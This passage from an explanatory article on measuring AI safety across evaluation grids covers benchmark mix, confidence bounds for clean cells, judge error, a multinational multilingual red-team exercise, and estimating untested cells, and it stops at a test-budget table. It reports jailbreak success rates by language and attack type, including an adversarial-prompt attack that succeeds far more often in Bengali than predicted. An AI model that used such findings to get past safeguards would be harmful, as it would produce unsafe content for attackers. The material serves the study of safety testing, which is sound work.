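Researchers have measured the effect of changing a benchmark's mix of questions, mostly in tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions in ten languages. Each question has labels for its subject, the skill it requires and whether it is specific to a culture. The researchers used it to build 1,000-question tests in four ways: by random sampling, by sampling within each subject category, and by copying the subject mix of two sources of test questions, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. They repeated this 100 times and compared the results of 15 open-weight models.

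A model's accuracy varied with the mix of questions, by 3.39 percentage points on average in English and 4.95 points in Korean. The largest shift was 7.25 points. In English, 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5%) also swapped rank between science questions and questions on art and sports.

Models with similar overall scores could also have different strengths. Among pairs within five points of each other in overall accuracy, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the median of their average gaps by subject was 4.70 points. Safety results could be more sensitive to the mix than these accuracy scores, because attack success rates can differ widely between cells. In the constructed row, changing from pooling to equal weights moves the average by nine points.

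A benchmark's mix of subjects can also distort comparisons between languages. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* finds that 76.1% of the questions in KMMLU, a Korean counterpart to the MMLU knowledge test, are on science, technology, engineering or mathematics, while more than half of the English MMLU is on the humanities and social sciences. If a model scores lower in Korean, the reason could be the language or the subjects. A safety tester would have the same problem if the French prompts were mostly about privacy and the English ones mostly about violent crime. BenchHub's labels show such differences. However, a question can have several subject labels, so the counts by subject may not add up to the number of questions.

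The researchers then matched the mix of questions to particular uses, as a tester does when weighting by use. For an English legal chatbot, they selected questions that involved legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. The top two models swapped places compared with a general test, so a company relying on the general ranking would have chosen a different model. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two stayed the same, but different models took third and fifth place. Neighbours in a ranking may differ only slightly in score, so this is better evidence that the mix can affect a choice than that the general ranking picks a bad model.

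Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a number called HARMONY to warn readers when an average represents its parts poorly. It works on any division of a benchmark into k parts. Part i contains a share wᵢ of the questions and has a score of aᵢ, and μ is the average score weighted by those shares. The calculation has three steps:

1. Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) ÷ b)²), which is close to 1 if the part's score is near the average and close to 0 if it is far away. The constant b depends on how widely the scores typically vary.
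2. pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ ÷ Σ wⱼKⱼ, which turns these values into shares that add up to 1.
3. HARMONY = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) ÷ log k, which is 1 if the shares are equal and 0 if one part has everything.

A benchmark therefore has a low HARMONY if a few parts dominate it or if some parts score very differently from the average. The three tested languages in the constructed row have a HARMONY of about 0.39 because English has most of the weight and Swahili's rate is so far from the average that its share is practically zero.

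Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, using groups of questions to which a model responded in similar ways. They then removed questions that were too similar to others and checked whether accuracy changed. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions with high HARMONY, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with low HARMONY. Some of the larger shifts may come from larger cuts, because the researchers removed more questions from benchmarks with lower HARMONY, using a formula that allows cuts of 5% to 50%. However, they also examined how sensitive the results were to the amount removed.

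They recommend publishing HARMONY next to the average score, and they acknowledge that a high value doesn't rule out narrow coverage. This is a serious limitation for a grid with gaps, because a part with no results doesn't enter the calculation. Telugu has no results, so it doesn't affect the 0.39. If the tester had also skipped Swahili, the worst cell, HARMONY for the remaining two languages would be about 0.45, and the average would seem more representative.

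## Whether a filled cell supports its number

The 30% rate for Swahili in the constructed row comes from three unsafe responses in ten tests. The standard 95% interval for that result is 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 10%, ten tests would still give three or more unsafe responses about 7% of the time. If a developer had promised to stay at or below 10%, the cell would therefore be weaker evidence of a broken promise than the 30% figure suggests.

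A filled cell can also mislead because the tester measured it differently from the cells next to it. For example, the translation may be bad or the judge may read one language better than another, and the fill rate doesn't show either problem.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose all n tests in a cell drew safe responses. If the tests are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

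(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the rate were any higher, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Tests, all safe | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
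| 24 | 12% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact bound for small medical trials. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because it harmed nobody in a small trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists also apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as one age group. A subgroup is like a cell, and its bound depends on the number of people in it, not in the whole trial. A tester with 10,000 clean responses spread evenly over 1,000 cells has ten in each, and can't rule out a failure rate of 25% in any particular cell.

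In the constructed grid in the first section, Model A gave no unsafe responses to 50 plain English prompts about violent crime, and Model B gave one. The upper bounds on their unsafe response rates are 5.8% and 9.1%. Anyone who concluded from these two cells that Model A is safer would be relying on a single response.

The formula can also be used to plan how many responses a test needs. Ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 clean responses, ruling out 5% takes 59, and ruling out 1% takes 299. At 299 per cell, the grid of 2,400 cells in the second section would need 717,600 responses for each model. Carter and Woolson suggest accepting less certainty in early studies. In their example, an existing cancer drug damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients given an added treatment have no hearing loss, that is enough to show with 90% confidence that the treatment brings the rate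 below 31%. A red team could also accept 90% confidence in a first pass over a large grid, where ruling out a rate of 10% would take 22 clean responses per cell.

### Clean cells in a large grid

If 100 cells each have 24 tests and a true unsafe-response rate of 5%, each cell has a 29% chance (0.95^24) of showing no unsafe responses, so about 29 cells will show none. About three will show four or more, a rate of at least 17%. A reader would take the first group for safe cells and the second for weak spots, although all 100 cells are equally risky.

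The 95% bound applies to a cell chosen in advance, so it is too low for a reader who searches the grid for zeros. If all 100 cells had a true failure rate of 12%, just above the bound, about five would still show no failures. To be 95% sure that all the bounds hold at once, the tester can divide the 5% by the number of cells. This raises the bound for a cell with no failures in 24 tests from 12% to 27%.

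Kaur instead asks how strongly a clean result favours one possible rate over another that is twice as high. The measure is the ratio of the chances of a clean result under the two rates. With 50 clean tests, a true rate of 5% makes the result 15 times as likely as a rate of 10% does. But a rate of 0.5% makes it only 1.3 times as likely as a rate of 1% does, and raising that ratio to ten would take 458 tests. A cell of 50 can therefore distinguish a poor model from a fairly good one, but hardly a fairly good one from a very good one. That may be enough for a common hazard such as insults, but a clean cell of this size is almost no evidence for a hazard where one bad response in a thousand matters.

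Kaur still treats clean results as evidence. If the question is whether a model's rate of unsafe responses is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, is stronger evidence than a single unsafe response would be.

### What the bound leaves out

The formula assumes independent tests. If a tester's 24 tests are four prompts, each in six slightly different wordings, and the model always treats the six alike, the cell has only four independent results. The upper bound is then 53% instead of 12%.

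It also assumes that the judge catches every unsafe response. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who see a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the study looked for them, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. If a judge catches only half of the unsafe responses, the bound for a clean cell doubles, from 5.8% to about 12% for 50 tests.

Finally, the bound describes a single attempt at prompts like those in the sample, but a persistent attacker can ask again. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama 2, an old open-weight model, without any attack. With one try per request, their strictest judge for these requests found no successes. With 100 tries per request at the same settings, it found at least one success for half of the requests.

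The two results are compatible because even a small chance per attempt adds up, as with the 392 attempts in the first section. A chance of about 0.7% would fit both, though real requests differ in difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their result doesn't measure the chance per attempt. The judge's false alarms also add up over repeated attempts. They calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes if it saw 50 responses to each. An informal check by hand put the true share at about 42%, so most of the effect is probably real.

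Even without an attacker, a prompt's label can change from one response to the next. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a judge labelled 20 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each prompt. The label of a single response matched the majority label of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority label of three responses matched it for 95%. By this standard, about four prompts in a cell of 50 would have the wrong label if each were asked once. Some of those errors cancel out in the cell's rate. But the standard is lenient, because a prompt that drew nine unsafe responses out of 20 would still count as safe.

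### The joint multilingual exercise

Larger samples don't make two cells comparable if the tests behind them differ. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) shows how many things can differ even when testers plan a grid together. Singapore led the exercise, and government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK also took part. The tests took place before February 2025.

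The teams tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The models appear in the published results as Model A and Model B, with no indication of which is which. The English test set had 699 prompts in five harm categories: 251 for jailbreaking, 148 for privacy, and 100 each for intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The teams translated prompts into the other nine languages by machine and by hand, and native speakers checked the translations. A third model then classified each response by whether it was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal. People also labelled the responses, and their labels took precedence in the published safety rates.

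The exercise lists jailbreaking as a fifth category of harm, but jailbreaking is a type of attack, not a hazard. As a result, the grid has no cell for a jailbreak that seeks, say, private information in Korean.

On average, 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English results. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about 50% of at least one model's responses to jailbreaking prompts were acceptable. Intellectual property was the strongest category in most languages.

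Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative and say the main aim was to improve testing methods. The limitations they list include the single test run per language and the small number of human labellers.

### Which cells the exercise filled

Ten languages and five categories make 50 cells for each model. The summary has no table of which ones the teams tested, but the chapters on individual languages give enough detail to reconstruct most of it:

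| Language | Jailbreaking | Privacy | Intellectual property | Violent crime | Non-violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | tested | tested | tested | tested | tested |
| French | tested | tested | tested | tested | tested |
| Japanese | tested | tested | tested | tested | tested |
| Mandarin | tested | tested | tested | tested | tested |
| Korean | tested | unclear | tested | unclear | unclear |
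| Kiswahili | tested | unclear | tested | unclear | unclear |
| Malay | tested | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Telugu | unclear | tested | tested | unclear | unclear |
| Farsi | empty | tested | tested | empty | tested |
| Cantonese | empty | tested | tested | empty | empty |

(Mandarin counts as complete because its chapter reports results from all three source datasets. The Telugu entries come from the examples in its chapter, which mentions "both the datasets" without naming them.)

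At least 32 of the 50 cells are filled and at least five are empty, so the fill rate is between 64% and 90%. The teams probably filled many of the unclear cells. The total of more than 6,000 translated prompts is hard to reconcile with the chapters. Nine full translations would make 6,291 prompts, but Cantonese had only 148 and Farsi 248, which limits the total to 5,289. The larger figure may include translations that the teams didn't use.

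Vij and colleagues say they may have left partly translated languages out of the headline figures, but they don't list which ones. Including them would have meant comparing averages over different cells, since Cantonese and Farsi have no jailbreaking prompts, the category where models did worst. For example, a model that responded acceptably to 50% of jailbreaking prompts and 90% of all others would score 76% across all 699 prompts, but 90% in a language without jailbreaking prompts.

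The Farsi chapter comes close to a real example. Of 496 responses from the two models, 21 were unacceptable in Farsi but acceptable in English, and six were unacceptable in both. This implies an acceptability rate of about 95% in Farsi, well above either model's overall mean. None of the responses was to a jailbreaking prompt.

A filled cell can combine very different results. The 251 jailbreaking prompts cover 16 attack types, or about 16 prompts per type. In French, both models gave acceptable responses to more than 90% of prompts of one type but only 20% of another. Even if a model had no failures on the 16 prompts for one type, the upper bound on its failure rate for that type would be 17%.

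### Differences between languages

English did worse than other languages on privacy, which surprised the teams. Its acceptability rate was about 8 percentage points below the best other language for Model A and about 14 points below for Model B. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the gap somewhat. If nine languages all had a true rate of 85% and 148 prompts each, chance alone would make the highest measured rate up to four points too high on average. The prompts also differ between languages. The Cantonese and Farsi privacy cells each contain only 48 prompts, all from a Japanese dataset, while the English cell has another 100 from MLCommons.

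A larger study makes the result less surprising. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. English had the highest rate of unsafe responses for 22 of the configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Many of the 61 are the same model at different sampling settings, so the pattern covers fewer than 22 models. They also checked whether Grok only seemed safer in other languages because it didn't understand the prompts. Just 2.2% of its responses showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

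Some of the smaller differences in the joint exercise amount to only a few responses. For one model, the Japanese team's own run on the Japanese dataset gave acceptability rates of 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English, which match 44 and 43 responses out of 48. The French team found that both models did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on the 36 prompts about private information, a difference of two or three prompts.

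The Korean comparison is much stronger, because it matches each prompt with its own translation. In 127 cases, a jailbreaking prompt worked in one language but not the other because the responses had different content. The prompt worked only in Korean in 98 of those cases and only in English in 29. If language made no difference, the cases should have split roughly evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven.

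### When a translated prompt is a different test

A matched comparison across languages depends on the translation. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds far more innocent. The Telugu team worked from English versions of Japanese prompts, so any error in the English carried over into the Telugu.

Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 prompts translated into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the raters found notable problems or worse in 11% of them. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", which a model can answer without failing a safety test. Across the whole dataset, translation quality was only weakly related to safety, and it explained about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in one language than in another. Bad translations therefore do little to explain a general difference between languages, but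 they can easily distort the result in a cell with few prompts.

Even a perfect translation can change whether a request is harmful. The Canadian team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by Canadian law. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

The models often responded in another language, too. One model responded to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and to another 42% in Mandarin. For Telugu, one model responded in English more than 75% of the time. Such a cell is weak evidence of how safe the model's Telugu text is, though it still shows what happens when somebody writes in Telugu, which matters if an attacker also reads English. Many other Telugu responses counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the prompt, and these would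 be better labeled "unusable" than "safe".

### Judge error that differs between cells

The exercise compared the judge's labels with people's labels in every language. The labels differed most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). In four of the ten languages, they differed in no more than 5% of cases. In the non-English languages where the teams tested jailbreaking, it caused more disagreement than any other category. Often, the response began with a warning but then gave harmful advice, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

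These percentages may mix two kinds of disagreement. The summary gives 8.3% for French, but in the French chapter people and the judge disagreed about acceptability only 3% of the time and about refusals 8%. A judge can fail to recognise a polite refusal without changing the safety rate.

The Japanese chapter separates the two. It gives full counts for 400 MLCommons prompts, which cover every category except jailbreaking:

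| Japanese responses | Unacceptable according to people | Of these, caught by the judge | Rate according to people | Rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 of 400 | 41 | 20% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 30 of 400 | 11 | 7.5% | 2.8% |

The judge missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable responses and nearly two thirds of Model 2's, and it never flagged an acceptable one. Its ratings make both models look safer than they are, especially Model 2. People found about 37% as many unacceptable responses from Model 2 as from Model 1, while the judge found 27% as many. Both rows use the same language, prompts and judge, so a tester can't assume that a judge's error rate is constant across models, even within one language.

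The human labels are also imperfect. The labellers could see which model had produced a response and what the judge had decided, which probably made them agree with the judge more often. Most languages had few labellers. In Korean, four reviewers disagreed on many cases, and some changed their minds when they looked again. French and English labellers also judged similar responses differently. But Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

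Nguyen and colleagues give the formula that links a judge's errors to the rate it reports. If a is the true rate, t the share of unsafe responses the judge catches, and f the share of safe ones it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = ta + f(1 − a)

If the judge's error rates differ between two cells, the cells' order can be reversed. Suppose the true rate of unsafe responses is 10% in English and 15% in Japanese. In English the judge catches 95% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, so the measured rate is 11.3%. In Japanese it catches half of the unsafe responses and flags no safe ones, so the measured rate is 7.5%. The model then looks safer in Japanese, and more tests would only make the wrong order look more certain.

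### A row that depends on the judge

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much changing the judge can alter the scores across a whole row. They tested eight attack types on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests each time, and scored the responses in three ways. The first was keyword matching, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences. The third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which followed written instructions to rate whether a response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

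| Average over three models | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

In the row for low-resource languages (those with little text for training models), the three models had rates of 92%, 100% and 96% with keyword matching, and 2%, 6% and 0% with the Qwen3 judge. This attack type ranked first of the eight with keyword matching and last with the Qwen3 judge. For one of the models, Vicuna, the researchers read the 50 responses a scoring model had selected. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

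Keyword matching is clearly wrong about those 31, but this doesn't prove the Qwen3 judge right about the rest. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent set of human labels, and they point out that two judges can disagree because they define success differently. The two stricter judges, Qwen3 and the classifier, disagree in both directions. The classifier counted none of the fictional scenarios as successes, while Qwen3 counted 37.3%, but the classifier counted many more successes than Qwen3 among the translated requests. A tester therefore can't convert one judge's rates into another's with a single correction for the whole grid.

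The number of attempts can have a similar effect. Under the original rules, rewriting the request had a success rate of 64% on Vicuna, and fictional scenarios had 32%. When the researchers allowed each method up to five responses per request and cut rewriting from five searches to one, rewriting fell to 16% and fictional scenarios rose to 66%. All these results come from small models and 50 requests, without repeated runs, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but a change from 96% to 2.7% is far too large to be chance.

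### Checks before comparing two cells

A tester comparing two cells should first make sure that they contain the same prompts, with the same number of attempts and the same rule for combining attempts. The tester can leave out any prompts that appear in only one cell. The next step is to check whether chance could explain the difference. With 50 tests in each cell, zero unsafe results in one and five in the other is borderline, because if the true rates were equal, all five would fall in the same cell about 5.6% of the time. With six unsafe results, the figure is 2.7%. When the prompts match one to one, it is better to count the prompts whose results differ between the cells, as the Korean team did.

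A native speaker should check that each translated prompt is still the same request and is still harmful under local law. If a prompt fails, the tester has to remove it from the cells for both languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, goes further and recommends that native speakers write prompts from scratch, since translated ones can miss harms that have no English equivalent. Prompts written this way are better for measuring how safe a model is in one language but worse for comparing languages, because they have no matching English prompt. A tester with enough money could use both kinds and report the results separately.

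Testers need to validate the judge in each cell. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing this separately for every language, and the Japanese results suggest doing it for every model as well. Human reviewers should label responses the judge called safe as well as those it flagged. In the Japanese counts, all 52 flagged responses were unacceptable, so a tester who reviewed only those would have found none of the judge's 59 errors.

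These checks need fairly large samples too. Zhang and colleagues had people label 300 responses to validate their judge, which is more than many testers do, but that is only 30 for each of ten languages. Even if people and the judge had agreed on all 30 in one language, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 9.5%. If two cells differ by less than that, the judge alone could account for the difference.

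## Estimating untested cells and choosing which to test

Testing a cell costs more than generating its fifty responses, because the tester also has to check translations and validate the judge in every language. Few testers could afford to test all 2,400 cells per model in the second section's example, let alone repeat the tests for each new version. Most of the grid will stay untested, so the tester has to decide which cells to test and whether to estimate the rest from those results.

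Estimating untested cells has worked well for benchmark scores. It is riskier in a safety grid, because an attacker needs only one combination whose estimate is badly wrong.

### Predicting scores from other scores

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, from June 2026, makes the strongest case for estimating untested cells. The researchers started with a larger table that was 7.6% full. They merged near-duplicates, then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for fewer than eight models. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. They found that two factors were enough to recover hidden scores well, and adding more made the predictions worse.

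The first factor is roughly general ability, and models with more of it tend to score higher on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. In blocks of the table without gaps, these two factors account for more than 90% of the variation between models.

Filling a table in this way is called matrix completion. The researchers' version, BenchPress, has four steps:

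1. Convert each percentage score s to log-odds, log(s ÷ (100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have an average of zero and a standard spread.
3. Fit the formula below to the filled cells, then use it to predict the empty ones.
4. Reverse the first two steps to turn the predictions back into percentages.

The formula in the third step is

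score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets measure how far the model and the benchmark are from the average. The model also has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the benchmark has v₁ and v₂. The products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ account for a model doing better on some kinds of benchmark than its overall level suggests. To find these numbers, the computer starts with random values for the benchmarks and finds the best-fitting values for the models. It then holds the models' values fixed, improves the benchmarks' values, and keeps alternating. A penalty on large values makes the fit less likely to reflect chance variation.

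This constructed example leaves out the rescaling. Suppose that, in log-odds, the overall level is 0 (50%), the model's offset is 1 and the benchmark's offset is −0.5. The offsets alone predict 0.5 (62%). If the model's two numbers are 0.8 and −0.2 and the benchmark's are 0.5 and 1, multiplying them in pairs and summing adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which raises the prediction to 0.7 (67%). The prediction doesn't require testing the model on that benchmark, but it does require other results in the model's row and in the benchmark's column.

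### How accurate the predictions are

When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. For pairs of models at least five points apart on a benchmark, the completed table had them in the right order 92.1% of the time.

They also tried it on 27 newer models, each time using only models released earlier. With five known scores for the new model, the median error was 4.83 points, and with ten it was 2.57. The second figure understates the prediction error, because the known scores count as predictions with no error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so with ten known, nearly half its errors were zero by definition.

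GPT-5.5 did slightly better than BenchPress at estimating scores from five similar models, with a median error of 3.5 points, when the prompt included the real names of the models and benchmarks. Without the names, the error was 4.7 points. GPT-5.5 may have memorized some published scores, which would not help with a cell that nobody has tested.

A median doesn't show how large the worst errors are. The researchers' intervals, meant to contain the true score 90% of the time, were about 27 points wide. With errors of that size in a safety grid, an estimated attack success rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from zero to about 24%.

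Some of BenchPress's predictions are much more accurate than others, so it gives each cell a risk score. The score is based on how much several prediction methods disagree, how many results the model and the benchmark have, and how closely that model and benchmark resemble others in the table. Among the fifth of cells with the lowest risk, the median error was only 1.8 points. A tester could also use the score to run the riskiest cells first.

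### One safety benchmark

Only one of the 133 benchmarks, a suite from the OLMES evaluation standard, is labelled as a safety test. The researchers found the best match for each benchmark among the others. The median correlation between a benchmark and its best match was 0.97. For the safety suite, the correlation was 0.62, the lowest of the 132 benchmarks with enough data, and the best match was HumanEval, a coding test.

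One benchmark isn't much evidence, and the 0.97 is probably too high, since some of those correlations rest on only five models. Still, it makes sense that general ability would predict coding scores better than it predicts refusals. A developer can make a capable model more or less likely to refuse without changing how well it writes code.

The table is also coarser than a red-team grid because each cell holds one overall score for a benchmark. The 4.6-point median error therefore doesn't measure how well the method would predict results for one hazard in one language under one type of attack. More results had been added by August 2026, but only 15.0% of the table's cells were full, across 129 models and 253 benchmarks. The median error was about the same, at 4.4 points.

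### Borrowing from similar models and cells

A benchmark score doesn't record what the model wrote, so Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, use the stored responses as well as the scores. They convert every prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treat two models as similar if they respond alike to similar prompts. The prompts don't have to be identical, which helps when each team wrote its own. To predict a missing score, they average the scores of the five most similar models that took the test.

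On 18 tasks in mathematics, translation, medicine and law, this gave an average error of 12.0 points when only ten models were available, against 13.9 for matrix completion. With all 93 models, a blend of the two methods had an error of 10.0 points against 10.5 for matrix completion alone, which could easily be chance. (These are averages, so they aren't comparable with the medians above.)

The gain was larger when each cell already had a little data. With one response per cell, the raw score was wrong by 29.2 points on average, and blending it with the estimate cut this to 12.6. With eight responses, blending cut the error from 9.2 to 7.3. A red team with a few responses in many cells may therefore benefit more from an estimate than one with no responses.

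Helm and colleagues hid cells at random, but they acknowledge that real gaps depend on the developer, the release date and how well people expect a model to do. If data are not missing at random, a method that does well on the randomly hidden cells may do worse on cells that everybody avoided.

An older alternative predicts places in a ranking instead of scores. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) averages each model's place over every ranking compatible with the known results, then adds up these averages over all tasks. Suppose Model A beats Model B on a task and nobody has tested Model C. C could come first, second or third, so its average place is second. This is a fair guess if the result is missing by accident, but a developer who expected to come last could get a middling place by skipping the test.

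Hierarchical regression, another common method, pulls each cell's rate towards the rates of similar cells. In its simplest form,

estimate = (unsafe responses + k × group rate) ÷ (tests + k)

where k works like a number of extra tests at the group's rate. The more alike the cells in a group are, the larger k should be. Take the Swahili cell from the averaging example, with three unsafe responses in ten tests, and suppose the group rate is 5% and k is 20. The estimate is 4 ÷ 30 = 13%. With 150 unsafe responses in 500 tests it would be 29%, because the cell's own data would outweigh the group. For Telugu, which has no tests, the estimate is simply the group's 5%.

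This is sensible for a noisy cell like Swahili. But for an untested cell, the method assumes the language is typical of its group, and the tester may have no evidence for that.

### Safety data with a language left out

Zhang and colleagues fitted a more elaborate hierarchical model to their 1.9 million responses. It has terms for each model's general safety, each prompt's difficulty and each language's difficulty. It also has terms for a model that is unusually weak or strong in one language, and for a prompt that is unusually difficult in one language. The fitting method keeps most of the prompt-and-language terms close to zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

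Accuracy here is the chance that the model assigns a higher predicted safety to a randomly chosen safe response than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the researchers hid | With prompt-and-language terms | Without them | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the results | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| A whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.701 |
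| A whole family of models | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

When a whole language was missing, the predictions were still quite good because a risky prompt tends to be risky in every language. But the prompt-and-language terms, which helped so much with random gaps, made no difference because there was no data in that language to estimate them from. When a family of models was missing, a simple average of other models' responses to the same prompt in the same language did better than the full prediction model.

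Their results give more support for estimating across hazards. Models that refused prompts about one kind of harm generally refused prompts about others, and the main factor behind the refusals was about seven times as large as the next. On a second set of prompts the ratio was only 3.3, just above the researchers' minimum of 3. A tester who knows how a model handles ten hazards in French therefore has a reasonable basis for guessing how it handles an eleventh.

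These were favourable conditions, though, because the grid was almost completely full before the researchers hid anything and the prompts had no added attacks. The results therefore don't show whether attack type can be estimated in the same way. A large prompt-and-language term can also come from a faulty test. The five largest terms all belonged to the prompt about hot-wiring a car, whose Bengali translation was wrong.

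### The Bengali interaction

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, did cross language with attack type. They sent 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, to six models in ten languages. Each request went out plain, with a logical-expression attack, and with an adversarial-prompt attack. Three languages are enough to show the problem for GPT-4o:

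| GPT-4o, unsafe responses | English | Turkish | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Adversarial prompt, predicted | – | 21% | 27% |
| Adversarial prompt, observed | 15% | 5% | 82% |

The predictions come from adding the separate effects of language and attack in log-odds. For Bengali, the calculation is as follows:

- Plain English: log(4 ÷ 96) = −3.18
- Plain Bengali: log(8 ÷ 92) = −2.44, so Bengali adds 0.74
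- English under attack: log(15 ÷ 85) = −1.73, so the attack adds 1.44
- Prediction for Bengali under attack: −3.18 + 0.74 + 1.44 = −1.00, or 27%

The prediction amounts to 54 unsafe responses, but there were 164. The three starting rates are uncertain because they are based on 8, 16 and 30 unsafe responses. If the cells are treated as independent, the prediction could range from about 12% to 49% by chance, still far below the observed 82%.

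Statisticians call it an interaction when the result for a combination differs from what the separate effects of its dimensions predict. The interaction made the attack far more successful than predicted in Bengali and less successful than predicted in Turkish, so a tester can't correct for interactions by adding a safety margin to every estimate. The Bengali result also doesn't reflect a general weakness to attacks. For the logical-expression attack in Bengali, adding the effects predicts 77%, but the observed rate was 63%, close to the 61% in English.

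Methods that use results from other models could learn an interaction if the models shared it, but these models often didn't. Under the adversarial-prompt attack, Turkish was the worst of the ten languages for Llama 3.1 70B, at 92%, and the best for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 0% across 200 responses in English, 13% in Bengali and 44% in Turkish, so its English result alone would have given no hint of the Turkish one.

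The same pattern appeared with another 520 requests, from AdvBench. GPT-4o's rate in Bengali was below 1% for plain requests and 92.5% under the adversarial-prompt attack, while in English the attack succeeded 11% of the time.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these rates don't describe OpenAI's current models. It also judged all the responses, including its own. Native speakers labelled 100 responses per language in nine of the languages, and their agreement was lowest in Bengali. Judge errors may therefore account for part of the 82%, but probably not for most of the gap. The example still shows how wrong a reasonable estimate can be, whether or not today's models have the same weakness.

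### Low rates in both margins

Testers could easily miss an interaction like this if they tried other languages only with plain requests and attacks only in English. Plain translated requests now rarely succeed. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested 47 such requests in four African languages, and only one model, DeepSeek, gave harmful responses more than 10% of the time. The sample was small, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

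Even without added attacks, some models have a non-negligible rate of unsafe responses. In tests across ten languages, Zhang and colleagues found rates from 2.3% to 28.1%, depending on the model and its sampling settings. GPT-4o's rate for plain requests in Bengali was only 8%, but a low rate for plain requests doesn't show that attacks in the same language would fail.

### Dividing a test budget

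Suppose a tester has one model and the grid of 12 hazards, 10 languages and 20 attack types, but can afford only 24,000 responses, a fifth of what the full grid would need at fifty per cell. One possible division is:

| Constructed budget | Cells | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority cells | 120 | 6,000 |
| Covering array | 240 | 12,000 |
| Random cells | 40 | 2,000 |
| Adaptive search | chosen as results come in | 4,000 |

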